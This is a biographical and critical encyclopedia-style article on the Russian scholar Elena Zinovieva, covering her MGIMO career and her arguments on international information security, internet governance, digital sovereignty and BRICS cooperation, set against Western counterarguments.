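# Elena Zinovieva: MGIMO scholar of international information security

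## Her degrees, posts, teaching and expert roles

Elena Sergeevna Zinovieva is a Russian political scientist who studies how states regulate the internet and negotiate over hostile uses of digital technology. She is a professor at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO) and has been deputy director of its research center on information security. She has written commentary for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, and is cited in Russian work on digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the networks, data and technology it depends on. Her surname, Зиновьева, is transliterated as Zinovieva, Zinovyeva or Zinov'eva, so a search for one spelling can miss some of her work.

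### MGIMO, the Russian degrees and a disputed term

MGIMO, a university under Russia's foreign ministry, trains diplomats. Its rector, Anatoly Torkunov, described its work on information security in a talk published in MGIMO's *Information Security* (2021), a volume of conference papers. He said that people trained in the field work in the diplomatic service, other federal agencies, the security services and business. MGIMO staff also join the government delegations that negotiate on the subject, and Torkunov counted scholarly support for Russian diplomacy among the university's tasks. A professor there therefore works for an institution that belongs to one of the negotiating parties. That doesn't make her arguments wrong, but it means that her agreement with the ministry is not a second, independent opinion.

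Russia has two research degrees, taken in sequence. The first, the Candidate of Sciences, is usually translated as PhD. In a note on another scholar's staff page, *Elena Razinkina*, HSE University puts it at the same international level as a PhD and explains that it allows its holder to rise to associate professor. The second, the Doctor of Sciences, is higher and requires a further dissertation. So the "PhD" in Zinovieva's older English biographies and the "Doctor of Political Science" in her newer ones are two different qualifications. Russian universities also distinguish the post of professor in a department from the academic title of professor, which the state confers separately.

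Zinovieva specializes in what Russian diplomats call international information security. Western governments mostly speak of cybersecurity, which means protecting networks, devices and data. The Russian term covers all of that and also the content that travels over the networks. *Ensuring International Information Security in the Practice of Russian Diplomacy*, a review of a 2021 book by O. A. Melnikova, lists manipulation of public opinion and interference in a country's internal affairs among the threats that Russia wants an international agreement to cover. Cybersecurity in the narrow sense covers a break-in at a power company's network, while international information security also covers a foreign social media campaign meant to turn voters against their government.

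Scholars are similarly split over what to call the space that needs securing. Zinovieva, Ignatov and colleagues (2025), in *International Internet Governance*, explain that Western authors often write of "cyberspace", a medium not tied to any territory. Russian authors prefer "information space", which they don't reduce to digital infrastructure, and they put more weight on state borders within it.

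The government revised the official definition of the Russian term in April 2021. In MGIMO's volume, Sergei Boiko, of the Russian Security Council staff, explained the thinking behind the new version. The aim is to keep peace and stability in the information sphere. International law comes first, adapted to the peculiarities of the technology. States deal with one another as equals however digitally advanced they are, and scholars, nongovernmental organizations and business also take part. Not all major powers share this approach. In *Prospective Trends in the Formation of an International Regime for Information Security*, Zinovieva placed the United States on one side of the main dispute, Russia and China on the other, and the leading European states in between.

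### From lecturer to professor

The main record of Zinovieva's career is the short author note that Russian journals print with each article. These notes give her degree and post at about the time of publication, but omit her first degree and the years of her dissertations, so only an earliest and a latest date are available for several steps in her career.

Zinovieva had her Candidate degree by about 2010. She signed an article from around that time, which includes internet statistics up to 2010, as a Candidate of Political Sciences and a lecturer in MGIMO's Department of World Politics. *Internet Governance through the Eyes of a Young Researcher*, a review of her first textbook by her colleague Elena Onishko, gives the title of her dissertation, which translates as "The Role of International Organizations and Institutions in Forming an International Regime of Internet Governance". In international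 relations, a regime is the set of rules, norms and bodies around which states' expectations converge in some field. Onishko, writing in August 2011 or later, called the defense recent.

By then Zinovieva was a senior lecturer. She still held that post when she wrote *The Impact of Internet Industry Companies on World Politics*, which dates from November 2012 or later because she credits a research contract of that month. Zinovieva (2015), *Challenges and Threats of the Global Information Society*, a paper from a conference at MGIMO that May, lists her as a PhD and associate professor. She had the same rank and degree in January 2019, when the journal *MGIMO Review of International Relations* put Zinovieva (2018), *Conceptualization of the International Cooperation in the Field of Science and Technology*, online.

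She signed the preface to MGIMO's 2021 volume as Doctor of Political Sciences and professor of the department. She therefore received the higher degree and the professorship between January 2019 and the end of 2021, or perhaps in late 2018, since journals can be slow to publish submissions. The title of her second dissertation is missing from these notes.

The most recent description of her dates from early 2026. *State Sovereignty under Digitalization*, the published abstract of Sergei Shitkov's doctoral dissertation, lists her as "Doctor of Political Sciences, professor, professor of the Department of World Politics". One "professor" is the academic title and the other is the post. In 2021 she signed with only the post, so she may have received the title later, but this is weak evidence because authors often leave titles out.

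*Cyber Diplomacy under Increased Competition Between the Great Powers* (Zinovieva, 2024) lists her MGIMO posts and a professorship in the Department of International Relations at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a large research university in Moscow. The journal received the article in October 2022 and accepted it that December, but published it only in the fourth issue of 2024, with web references rechecked that August. The HSE affiliation therefore dates from some point in those two years. Shitkov's 2026 entry for her mentions only MGIMO, so it is unclear whether she still teaches at HSE.

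*Our Authors*, an undated list of contributors on the journal site intertrends.ru, also identifies her as chief researcher at MGIMO's Neurolaboratory. The list is unlikely to be older than 2019, because it gives her the Doctor's degree. It does not describe what the laboratory does or what she did there.

According to the same notes, a federal program to support academic staff paid for the article on internet companies. The Russian Science Foundation, a state funder, supported the 2015 paper through a project on long-term forecasting in international relations, and the ministry responsible for science paid for the 2018 and 2024 articles. The state has therefore supported her work at each stage from senior lecturer to professor, though public funding is normal for university research in Russia, as it is elsewhere.

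### The Center for International Information Security

Zinovieva was deputy director of MGIMO's Center for International Information Security by 2021. One source is an interview with the Uzbek news agency Dunyo, in *View from Russia*, which she gave in Tashkent at an expert forum on information security for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The interview is undated but probably dates from the second half of 2021, because she mentions a Russian–American summit "in June of this year" and describes the pandemic as a current concern. The center's full name ends with "and Science and Technology Policy" in the interview and in her 2021 preface to a volume, but with "and Scientific and Technical Cooperation" in that volume's publication details.

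She also told Dunyo that Andrei Krutskikh ran the center. He was then the Russian president's special representative for international cooperation on information security and head of the foreign ministry's department for the same subject. As the center's deputy director, Zinovieva therefore worked under the diplomat in charge of the policy it studied. They had written an article together in 2014 on technology in world politics. Her remarks in Tashkent were part expert comment and part diplomacy. She backed Russia's proposal for a worldwide convention against cybercrime and said that the center was open to working with Uzbek universities.

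The center's conference on information security and the pandemic, held at MGIMO on 20 May 2021, shows her work there most clearly. Zinovieva moderated the opening session and the panel on the digital divide, gave a paper on that divide, and edited the 340-page proceedings, which contain 37 papers. The opening speakers included Krutskikh and Boiko, and later panels covered rules of conduct for states, gaps in digital capacity, international law and the role of business.

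Zinovieva states in her preface that the volume was meant to give academic support to Russia's foreign policy on information security and to widen the range of research. She attributes the timing to the new policy document that the president had signed five weeks earlier. Bai Yajie wrote on China's approach, and other contributors covered Southeast Asia and the NATO countries. The book is a good guide to how Russian officials and the scholars around them saw the subject in 2021, but it is much less useful for learning how their critics would have answered.

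She was still deputy director according to the author note in her cyberdiplomacy article. In 2026 Shitkov lists only her professorship, but that is not enough to conclude that she had left the post.

### Teaching and supervision

Torkunov told the 2021 conference that MGIMO teaches international information security to undergraduates, master's students and postgraduates, and in courses for working professionals. He also mentioned a three-volume textbook on the subject, published in 2019 under Krutskikh's general editorship. He did not say who teaches the courses, and Zinovieva's author notes do not list hers. Her writing for students gives clearer evidence of her teaching.

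Her 2011 textbook, *International Internet Governance: Conflict and Cooperation*, has six chapters and seems to have grown out of her Candidate dissertation. According to Onishko, each chapter starts with definitions and theory, moves to facts and figures, and ends with short conclusions, review questions and a reading list. The opening chapters introduce the internet as the main infrastructure of the "global information space" and tell the history of its governance. Later chapters cover the intergovernmental bodies involved, above all the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms), and the expert organizations that built the network and still help to run it. Russia's position in the negotiations gets particular attention.

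Onishko liked the treatment of Russia and thought that events had borne out the book's claim that states were not weakening as the internet grew. But she thought that after the Arab Spring, the wave of protests that began in late 2010, the book needed more on how the internet affects domestic politics and democratization. She also wanted more on how governments use the internet in diplomacy. Zinovieva published an article on American digital diplomacy in 2013. Onishko was a colleague who taught in another department of MGIMO, but her criticism was specific.

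The 2025 book by Zinovieva and colleagues covers the same subject again under the same main title. This time she was editor and one of nine authors. In the foreword, Andrei Vorobyov, director of the organization that coordinates Russia's national domains, .RU and .РФ, recommends the book to ordinary internet users as well as specialists. The book again opens with definitions and history, and it adds newer subjects such as cryptocurrencies and artificial intelligence. Its print run was 300 copies.

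The record shows her supervising one dissertation, Shitkov's, for the degree of Doctor of Political Sciences. He wrote it in her department, with Zinovieva as his scientific consultant (the Russian term for the adviser on a second dissertation, whose author is already a qualified researcher). He was due to defend it on 3 March 2026 before a council at RUDN University in Moscow. The 2025 book lists him as acting rector of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, with a Candidate degree in law, and he had already written with Zinovieva on digital sovereignty.

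Two scholars, Shitkov and Natalia Tsvetkova, formally reviewed the 2025 book before it came out. Tsvetkova, acting director of the Institute for US and Canadian Studies at the Russian Academy of Sciences, had contributed to the 2021 conference volume, and Shitkov then listed her among the three official examiners of his dissertation. The other two examiners came from St. Petersburg State University and HSE, and Moscow State University was to give a separate opinion. Still, some of the formal judgments on work by Zinovieva and her adviser's circle come from people who have worked with her. This is hard to avoid in a small specialty, but it is a reason to give those judgments a little less weight.

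### Expert and editorial roles

Outside the university, Zinovieva writes commentary that appears on the Russian International Affairs Council's author page *Elena Zinovieva*. Her articles there cover the expansion of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, digital borders, and a joint American and Russian draft resolution about information security. In another article, she criticizes the principles of the UN's Global Digital Compact as "biased and unbalanced". The council describes her on the page only as an author and does not mention membership or a post.

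Her other recorded expert roles were at the forum in Tashkent and the conference in Moscow. Torkunov said that MGIMO staff sit on negotiating delegations, but he gave no names, and there is no mention of such work in her author notes or the Tashkent interview, so it is unclear whether she has done it. No source here lists her on a journal's editorial board, though she may well have served on one, as professors often do.

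## Her case for international rules on information security, and the case against

Zinovieva argues that states need binding UN rules on how they use ICT against one another, and that governments should lead in running the internet. Russia officially holds both positions. In 2014 she published an analysis of Russia's initiatives in the field and another article, *International Cooperation in Ensuring Information Security*. In the second, she concluded that experience of security cooperation in space could help in the information sphere. One weakness in the comparison is that few states can launch a rocket and launches are hard to hide, whereas in her later article on the information security regime she describes information weapons as fairly easy to get and hard to trace.

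### Technology and the politics of its makers

Her 2018 article on scientific and technological cooperation gives the clearest account of the theory behind her position. She prefers constructivism, a school that explains politics through shared ideas and social relations as well as material power. Much writing on world politics, she says, instead treats technology as a force that develops by itself and then changes society. In the constructivist view, people build a technology within particular institutions and for particular ends, and its use then shapes institutions. When the technology spreads abroad, it brings some of its makers' social arrangements with it, and people attached to other arrangements resist. States therefore compete over how a technology is designed and who runs it.

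Her example is the internet. The US Defense Department paid for the early network, and researchers under contract to it did the technical coordination. From the late 1980s other governments wanted a say in how the internet was run. The US government instead gave the management of domain names to ICANN, a nonprofit set up in California in 1998, which also allocates blocks of internet addresses. Under this model, called multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society sit beside governments in the bodies that run the internet. In 2006 the UN added an Internet Governance Forum, where all these groups take part as equals, but the forum only hosts discussion and ICANN kept its functions.

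Supporters of the multistakeholder model say it is the most effective way to run a global network. Zinovieva replies that it also suits American interests very well, and that it does more to preserve existing power than to strengthen non-state groups. She cites Madeline Carr of University College London, who attributes the model's success to the political weight of the United States and the EU and doubts that it can meet democratic standards of accountability. Carr's agreement helps Zinovieva's case because it comes from outside the Russian debate.

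Zinovieva gets one fact wrong in this part of the article. She writes that the agreement giving the US Commerce Department control over ICANN was last extended on 30 September 2016, but the department let its contract with ICANN expire that day. ICANN is still a Californian corporation under American law, so her complaint remains partly valid, but the US government no longer supervises it by contract.

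Her second case is the security talks at the UN. In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution that created a working group open to all member states. The group could consult companies, NGOs and scholars, but governments made the decisions. According to the article's English abstract, internet governance is also moving towards cooperation mainly between governments. Her theory alone doesn't support this forecast, because if technology carries its makers' arrangements with it, one could equally expect ICANN to last. The forecast also depends on the judgment that American dominance is fading and that the rules will change as it does.

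### The 2013 and 2021 monographs

Zinovieva expanded her 2013 monograph, *International Information Security*, into a 280-page book in 2021, *International Information Security: Problems of Multilateral and Bilateral Cooperation*. Dmitry Fatykhov's 2024 review, *Theoretical and Practical Aspects of International Information Security under Current Conditions*, gives the most detailed account of the later book. Fatykhov was a degree candidate in her department, so his praise is weak evidence of the book's quality, and his objections are more informative.

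The book names three main sources of threat: states, terrorist organizations and criminal groups. Businesses, online networks and individuals matter more than they used to, and some information weapons are cheap enough for small states and non-state groups. An attacker may steal strategic information, sway public opinion or damage physical infrastructure. Zinovieva considers military and political uses of ICT the most serious danger.

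The review's example of physical damage is the Stuxnet worm, which it places in the control system of Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station. Stuxnet in fact targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it damaged centrifuges. The error may be Fatykhov's, not Zinovieva's.

Most of the book concerns cooperation. Zinovieva describes two rival UN bodies: the Open-ended Working Group, which all member states could join, and the Group of Governmental Experts, which had 25 members and which, in her account, Washington promoted. She puts much of the blame for the difficult talks on the United States, which led the world in technology and had little reason to accept limits. But the United States didn't invent the expert groups, which her cyberdiplomacy article lists among the achievements of Russian diplomacy.

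Her survey of regional bodies follows the same division:

- **Shanghai Cooperation Organisation** (Russia, China and Central Asian states, among others): in 2009 it drew up the first international agreement on information security that its parties signed and ratified.
- **Commonwealth of Independent States:** it works on bringing its members' laws into line.
- **BRICS and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc:** most of their members support Russia's call for common rules.
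- **OSCE, the European security organization:** its work on the subject slackened after 2016.
- **EU and NATO:** the EU has moved closer to NATO's approach since 2014, while NATO concentrates on deterring opponents and does not try to write general rules.

Zinovieva wants UN bodies, chiefly the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), to take over the management of the internet, which she calls depoliticization. Yet by Fatykhov's account she also finds the ITU extremely politicized and oriented towards the West. He agrees with that criticism but does not ask why such a body would manage the internet neutrally.

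He does object to her distinction between information infrastructure and the traditional kind, and between information weapons and conventional ones. He argues that the war in Ukraine has shown how closely they are linked, since drones and networked command combine the two. Ordinary explosives can also cut a data cable. His example is the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, in the same waters as the Russian fiber-optic cables that serve Kaliningrad. He agrees with her that such attacks are unlikely on a large scale, but thinks even a few could cause serious disruption. If her treaty covered only digital attacks, it would miss some of the simplest ways to take down a network.

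### The norm life cycle and the call for a treaty

The cyberdiplomacy article, accepted in 2022 and printed in a 2024 issue, contains her fullest argument for turning existing norms into law. She takes its framework from the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" propose a standard of behavior and try to persuade others to accept it. If enough states do, the norm spreads in a cascade and institutions adopt it. In the last stage, states internalize the norm, taking it for granted and no longer arguing about it.

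Zinovieva thinks one such cycle has already failed. In the early 2010s the United States promoted a free internet without state borders, and governments have since turned away from the idea. She quotes a 2022 report in which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, conceded that the open global internet had not come about and probably never would. That April the Biden administration and about 60 partners issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet in support of openness. She points out that the signatories made up less than a third of the UN's members. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because Finnemore and Sikkink themselves put the usual tipping point for a norm at about a third of states.

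In her view, a new cycle has begun with several rival norm entrepreneurs. Russia and China promote respect for sovereignty, the EU promotes data protection, and the United States prefers rules agreed among its allies. She places digital norms at the first stage of the cycle because states still disagree about how to develop and apply them, and because no binding document contains them. She accepts that the main norms already exist in UN reports and resolutions. She counts 11 in the 2018 resolution, but it contains 13, the number given in the 2025 book she edited. The 2015 expert report on which the resolution drew has 11.

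Her choice of stage is open to question. UN members had repeatedly endorsed these norms by the time she wrote, which looks like at least the start of a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink don't require norms to be legally binding to reach that stage. Zinovieva in effect adds that requirement, which makes a treaty look like the next step in their theory when it is her own policy recommendation.

She also gives practical reasons. Without an agreed regime, she fears, a dispute over a cyberattack could escalate to the use of conventional weapons or even weapons of mass destruction. States also disagree about how to assign blame. The United States and its allies want to name attackers by political decision, while Russia demands legal proof. She wants states to move in steps from norms to law, ending with the UN convention on information security that Russia first proposed in 2011.

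In her article on the regime, she argued that bilateral agreements build the trust that wider talks need, and she described the one Russia and China signed in May 2015. The 2021 book adds Russia's agreements with India and South Africa. These agreements are weak evidence for her argument because the governments involved largely agreed already. Russia's relationship with the United States is a harder test. She traced its history in an article with I. O. Yanikeeva (2022). In 2021 the two governments jointly sponsored a UN resolution on information security, which she discussed for the Russian International Affairs Council. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, but a year later there were again two competing texts.

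### The case for existing law and voluntary norms

Western governments reject the premise that no law governs what states do online. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2012 speech that established principles of international law apply in cyberspace. A UN expert group that included a Russian member reached the same conclusion about the UN Charter in 2013. The ban on the use of force and the rules that protect civilians in war apply whatever weapon is used. On this view, a new treaty could do harm by suggesting that states had no obligations until it took effect.

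The American law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011) that compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. Arms control works when each side can check what the other is doing. Inspectors can count missiles but not pieces of hostile code, and a government can deny an attack or leave it to nominally private hackers. The treaty would then restrain only the states that chose to obey it. States can agree on voluntary norms sooner than on a treaty, and can still cite them when they impose sanctions on an offender.

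The third objection concerns freedom of speech. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the UN. It would have committed states to curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". A government could apply those words to nearly any criticism of itself. Western states feared that the code would give international approval to censorship.

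### Whether content is a threat

Zinovieva answers that messages can do as much damage as malicious code, and that the West now sees this too. Her 2021 book notes that the US government began to treat influence over public opinion as a security matter after the 2016 presidential election, when American agencies accused Russia of interference. The point is fair because a government that condemns foreign influence campaigns can't also say that content never threatens security.

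Critics reply that a covert operation by a foreign intelligence service is different from citizens using social media to organize a protest, and that the Russian concept covers both. Zinovieva's own writing supports them. In the article on the regime, she recommends a regional system for the former Soviet states partly because it would remove the threat of "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that have brought down several governments in the region. Russia's draft convention, as she quotes it, protects free speech online but lets governments restrict access to information for national and public security.

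The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 on Russia's initiative, mostly follows the narrower view of which crimes to cover, which was as much as other states would accept. According to the 2025 book, it deals with unauthorized access, illegal interception, fraud, money laundering and the sexual abuse of children. It leaves extremist and terrorist uses of ICT to a possible later protocol.

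The convention's rules on evidence are much broader. They provide for cooperation over electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Russia's 2022 law against "false information" about its armed forces carries longer sentences. Human rights groups opposed the convention largely because of this breadth, although states may refuse requests they believe are politically motivated.

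### Whether states need a new treaty

Zinovieva's view of existing law is closer to her opponents' than the diplomatic dispute suggests. She writes that the principle of non-intervention and the ban on force also apply in digital space, and that humanitarian law is outdated in form but not in substance. It already protects a hospital's computer systems, for example. She finds the law hard to apply, however, because many networks serve both soldiers and civilians, and a civilian server has no equivalent of the red cross on an ambulance. She cites a group of Russian and American experts who proposed distinguishing marks for protected systems. These problems are a good reason to clarify the law, though states could do much of that without a comprehensive treaty.

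Voluntary norms have done little to restrain determined states. In 2015 the UN experts agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. That December hackers cut off power to part of Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies such accusations. But the UN Charter is binding and has not stopped states from attacking one another either, so it is hard to say what a new treaty would have changed. The case also makes it harder for Russia to win trust as the treaty's main sponsor.

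Recent negotiations offer evidence for both sides. The cybercrime convention shows that UN members can agree on a binding text about ICT, and the 2025 book presents it as confirmation that new law is in demand. But the convention deals with criminals, whom most governments want to catch, and doesn't limit what states do to one another. Russia, China and many European states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, while the United States did not.

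The Open-ended Working Group, which did discuss the conduct of states, finished in July 2025 without a treaty. Its members agreed by consensus to replace it with the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum. The 2025 book, printed that March, had accused France and its partners of trying to substitute a format convenient for the West. The new forum is a compromise, with a single body open to all states for Russia and, for the West, permanence and a basis in the existing voluntary norms. Russia can still argue for its convention there, but a decision needs consensus.

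### Whether states should lead

Zinovieva doesn't want to exclude companies and engineers. The 2025 book gives governments the "leading, coordinating" role but values the others' expertise. It also lists drawbacks of the multistakeholder model: many different interests are hard to reconcile, and poorer countries often can't afford to take part in the meetings. These chapters are unsigned, so a co-author may have written them, but they match her articles.

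Defenders of the present system reply that it works. Private companies built most of the network and pay for it, and the same book attributes the internet's reliability partly to its decentralization. Defenders also fear that an intergovernmental body would turn technical decisions into diplomatic bargaining. On 28 February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused two days later, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. The refusal weakens the claim that ICANN is a tool of Washington, though a future American government could still try to use the law against it.

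Zinovieva's forecasts on this subject have a mixed record. In the article on the regime, whose web references date from August 2016, she suggested that Washington might release ICANN from the Commerce Department's control to avoid handing its functions to the ITU. The release came within weeks, although the US government had announced the plan in 2014. She also thought it highly likely that the United States would give up its leading position at a UN summit on the information society in 2020. By the 2021 book she had moved that hope to 2025. Fatykhov doubted it, because rivalry with China made American concessions less likely.

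He was right. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that had led to the Internet Governance Forum. The Assembly made the forum permanent and reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach, and ICANN kept its role in managing the domain name system. Her forecast has been more accurate on security, where the new Global Mechanism leaves decisions to governments and lets any state object to the accreditation of an NGO or company that lacks formal UN status.

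## Digital sovereignty and the turn to artificial intelligence

Zinovieva is best known for her work on the internet, but she has written about technology more generally since early in her career. In 2010 she and Andrei Krutskikh contributed a chapter on the politics of science and technology to a book on global problems. *Informatization and Macrotechnologies* (Zinovieva and Krutskikh, 2014) discusses information technology alongside other inventions that change world politics. In Russian economic writing, a macrotechnology is usually all the knowledge and industry needed to make a class of products, such as aircraft or reactors. The article compares the information revolution with the nuclear revolution of the mid-20th century and predicts further upheavals from nanotechnology, biotechnology and new sources of energy. Its abstract doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

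They borrow their framework from the American political scientist Eugene Skolnikoff, who identified four ways in which technology affects international affairs. Technology can change the structure of the international system, including which actors matter in it. It can change processes such as diplomacy, war and trade. It can give governments new problems and new constraints, some set by the laws of nature. And it can change what governments know about one another and the ideas scholars use to explain them. The scheme classifies effects but doesn't predict which will matter most, so it applies as easily to AI as to nuclear weapons.

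Her later work is mostly about the first of these effects. In *Megatrends in World Politics and Technological Development*, a chapter in a Routledge book, Zinovieva (2023) describes a trend towards "technological bipolarity". The 2021 monograph had already noted that the United States and China have much of the influence over ICT. If she is right, Russia is not one of the poles and has to worry about depending on other countries' technology.

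### What she means by digital sovereignty

Zinovieva wrote about internet governance and digital sovereignty in a 2020 article, and about digital sovereignty in international practice in a 2023 article with Sergei Shitkov. She explains the term in two commentaries for the Russian International Affairs Council. In *BRICS Agenda for Digital Sovereignty*, Ignatov and Zinovieva (2024) define it as a state's independence in the digital sphere and its ability to carry out its chosen information policy at home and abroad. Such a state controls the networks on its territory, has its own software, search engines and social media, and helps write international rules. It also has "data sovereignty", which means either keeping data in the country or applying national law to data held elsewhere.

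*Digital Sovereignty in Russia and China*, which Zinovieva and Bai Yajie wrote in about 2023, adds routers, chips and other hardware. They admit that the concept is very broad. In their account, the Arab Spring persuaded many governments that messages from abroad could threaten them, and governments also acted to protect critical infrastructure. They also quote four principles that Fang Binxing, the "father" of China's system of internet filtering, put forward in 2011: a state should fully control its segment of the internet, it should be able to defend that segment, all states should have equal rights to internet resources, and no state should control the root servers that give access to another country's segment.

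No country meets the whole definition. Even the United States relies on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. Sovereignty in this sense must therefore be a matter of degree, but Zinovieva doesn't say how much is enough or which parts a government should fund first. She isn't alone. *Contesting Digital Sovereignty*, the introduction to a Cambridge University Press book, describes a subject on which scholars disagree more than they agree. Ignatov (2025), in *Comparative Study of Policies for Implementing State Digital Sovereignty by BRICS Members*, divides digital sovereignty into five areas: supply chains, infrastructure, platforms, content and data flows. This division is easier to use because a government can be strong in one area and weak in another.

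### Why she thinks fragmentation is incomplete

In 2022 Zinovieva published an article on digital borders in the Russian journal *Polis*, using critical geography, which studies how people and institutions create borders. She drew on this work in her cyberdiplomacy article, where she argues that states are fencing off parts of the internet but that the division is not absolute. Supply chains still connect political rivals, and cross-border data flows keep growing. She also quotes Russian and EU officials who say that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation. The supply chains and data flows are good evidence for her argument, but the officials' statements are weak evidence because few governments would describe their own policy as isolation.

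Her position makes most sense if one separates the network from what people can do on it. Users in Moscow and Berlin rely on the same protocols and domain name system, but they can't open all the same sites. She adds that the remaining connections can cause conflict. Foreign suppliers can put pressure on a country that depends on their chips or cloud services.

The same article also uses "fragmentation" to mean the splitting of audiences into communities that each follow their own news and values. Digital borders didn't cause this splitting, and removing them wouldn't reverse it. She writes that a foreign ministry can no longer address a country as a whole and has to speak separately to groups such as human rights defenders, patriots and opponents of vaccination. Platforms make the problem worse by showing people what they already agree with.

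### The objection from cost and control

Critics of digital sovereignty have two main objections. They say it is expensive, because each country pays for its own version of services that already exist and loses the benefits of scale and competition. They also say it gives governments tools of political control, since a system that can block malicious traffic can also block an opposition website. Researchers in Russia study this tension too. In a 2026 article on the government of digital platforms, Diskin says that blocking and slowing foreign services conflicts with innovation and users' rights, and treats this conflict as a structural dilemma.

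In her commentary with Bai, Zinovieva argues that digital sovereignty "does not entail restricted access but rather the manageable openness" of a country that cooperates while staying independent. But they also write that sovereignty in both Russia and China includes control over content, and they call Russia's 2022 ban on several Western platforms a further step towards sovereignty. She may mean only that each state should decide for itself how open to be, in which case "manageable openness" sets no limit on what a state may restrict.

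The commentary also says, too generously, that for a long time Russia's policy did not involve controlling content or limiting access to Western platforms. Russia has had a national blacklist of websites since 2012. It blocked LinkedIn in 2016 and tried to block Telegram from 2018 to 2020. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to preinstall Max, a state-backed messenger, on new phones. These measures make the objection about control stronger than it was when she wrote.

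When she discusses costs, she points to what countries have gained. State support and limits on Western companies helped China build a large technology industry, and in Russia local course providers such as Stepik and Skillbox replaced Coursera. China is a good example, but it has a home market of more than a billion people. Course websites are also much easier to replace than processors. A Taiwanese manufacturer made Russia's own Baikal and Elbrus chips until the 2022 sanctions. Zinovieva and Bai write that Russian policy now relies largely on cooperation with China, which may partly replace one dependence with another.

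Her best example, which she mentions only briefly, is the national payment system. When Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in March 2022, their Russian-issued cards kept working inside the country because a domestic system processed the payments. That system was worth building, but it doesn't follow that a national search engine or messenger is too, and she doesn't weigh the costs of each.

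### Technology cooperation in BRICS

If most states can't build everything themselves, they need partners, and Zinovieva looks for them in BRICS. In *The Role of BRICS in the International ICT Security Regime*, an English version of a 2023 article, Zinovieva and Ignatov (2024) compared the strategy papers, summit commitments and UN votes of the five members at the time. All five wanted sovereignty over ICT. Russia, India and China gave digital security high priority, while Brazil and South Africa cared more about access to technology. Zinovieva and Ignatov conclude that BRICS is most useful for agreeing on common positions before UN negotiations.

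In the January 2024 commentary on enlargement, Ignatov and Zinovieva expected infrastructure to remain the main focus, with China especially influential. They thought that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iran might favor closer cooperation on controlling content. They exaggerate the group's unity by mistakenly counting South Africa among the countries that see the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention as a threat to sovereignty. South Africa signed the convention in 2001, though it has not ratified it.

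They also worried that a larger BRICS would find it harder to decide by consensus, citing the dispute between Egypt and Ethiopia over the Nile. This was a sensible concern. In April 2025 the group's foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint declaration, reportedly because Egypt and Ethiopia both objected to wording on reform of the UN Security Council. The leaders did agree that July, and issued a separate statement that gave the UN the central role in governing AI.

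### The Global Digital Compact

In the cyberdiplomacy article in 2022, Zinovieva opposed the UN's planned Global Digital Compact, writing that it would strengthen Western technology companies by replacing rules for states with unenforceable rules for business. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In her commentary that autumn, she called the compact's principles biased and unbalanced and objected that it put companies and civil society on the same level as governments and neglected sovereignty. She also criticized its "Western" approach to human rights and gender.

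She also argues that the compact treats the digital divide as a lack of connections and skills. For her, the deeper problem is "digital neo-colonialism", in which a few Western companies restrict the transfer of technology and keep poorer countries dependent on them. In support, she counts 35 uses of "gender" in the Pact and four of "sovereignty", but word counts are weak evidence of what a text commits anyone to do. Her argument about the cost of taking part, which the 2025 book also lists as a drawback, is stronger. She argues that campaign groups that rely on Western money don't gain equal influence from an equal right to speak.

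Supporters of the present system read the same kind of language differently. In its *GDC Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, wanted to keep the April 2024 draft's strong references to the multistakeholder model. It also welcomed wording that pointed to a single, decentralized internet free of top-down control.

Zinovieva misleadingly writes that 143 states voted for the Pact. They voted for a motion, proposed by the Republic of the Congo on behalf of the African states, not to consider a Russian amendment against UN intervention in domestic affairs. The General Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Zinovieva attributes developing countries' support partly to their wish to avoid a political quarrel and help the UN out of its crisis. That may be true of some, but the African group took the lead in defending the text against Russia.

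### *Digital International Relations*

Zinovieva also widened her subject by editing *Digital International Relations* (Baykov and Zinovieva, 2023) with Andrey Baykov, an associate professor at MGIMO. The book brings together scholars of politics, law, economics and education. Its publisher, Palgrave Macmillan, presents it as the start of a new line of interdisciplinary research for diplomats and for scholars of international relations and law. Palgrave lists 21 chapters in five parts, on Russia's place in the field, sovereignty, law, the economy, and education and research.

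According to the abstract of the chapter by Vera Rusinova, a specialist in international law, no existing rule on respect for sovereignty can simply be applied to ICT, and both sides of the legal debate ultimately require new law. This complicates Zinovieva's position, because it supports her call for a treaty but weakens any claim that digital sovereignty is already an established legal principle.

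A library record of the book gives a different list of 35 chapters, including one on ethical approaches to AI in Russia, the United States and China. That list omits Rusinova's chapter, so it probably reflects an earlier plan. It gives no author for the AI chapter, so the chapter is poor evidence of Zinovieva's views on AI.

### What she has said about AI

Zinovieva has said much less about AI than about the internet. According to Fatykhov's review, her 2021 monograph includes AI in a list of trends with cloud storage, cryptocurrencies and the "internet of things". The review's remarks on AI-guided weapons in Ukraine and on the EU's AI Act appear to be Fatykhov's own.

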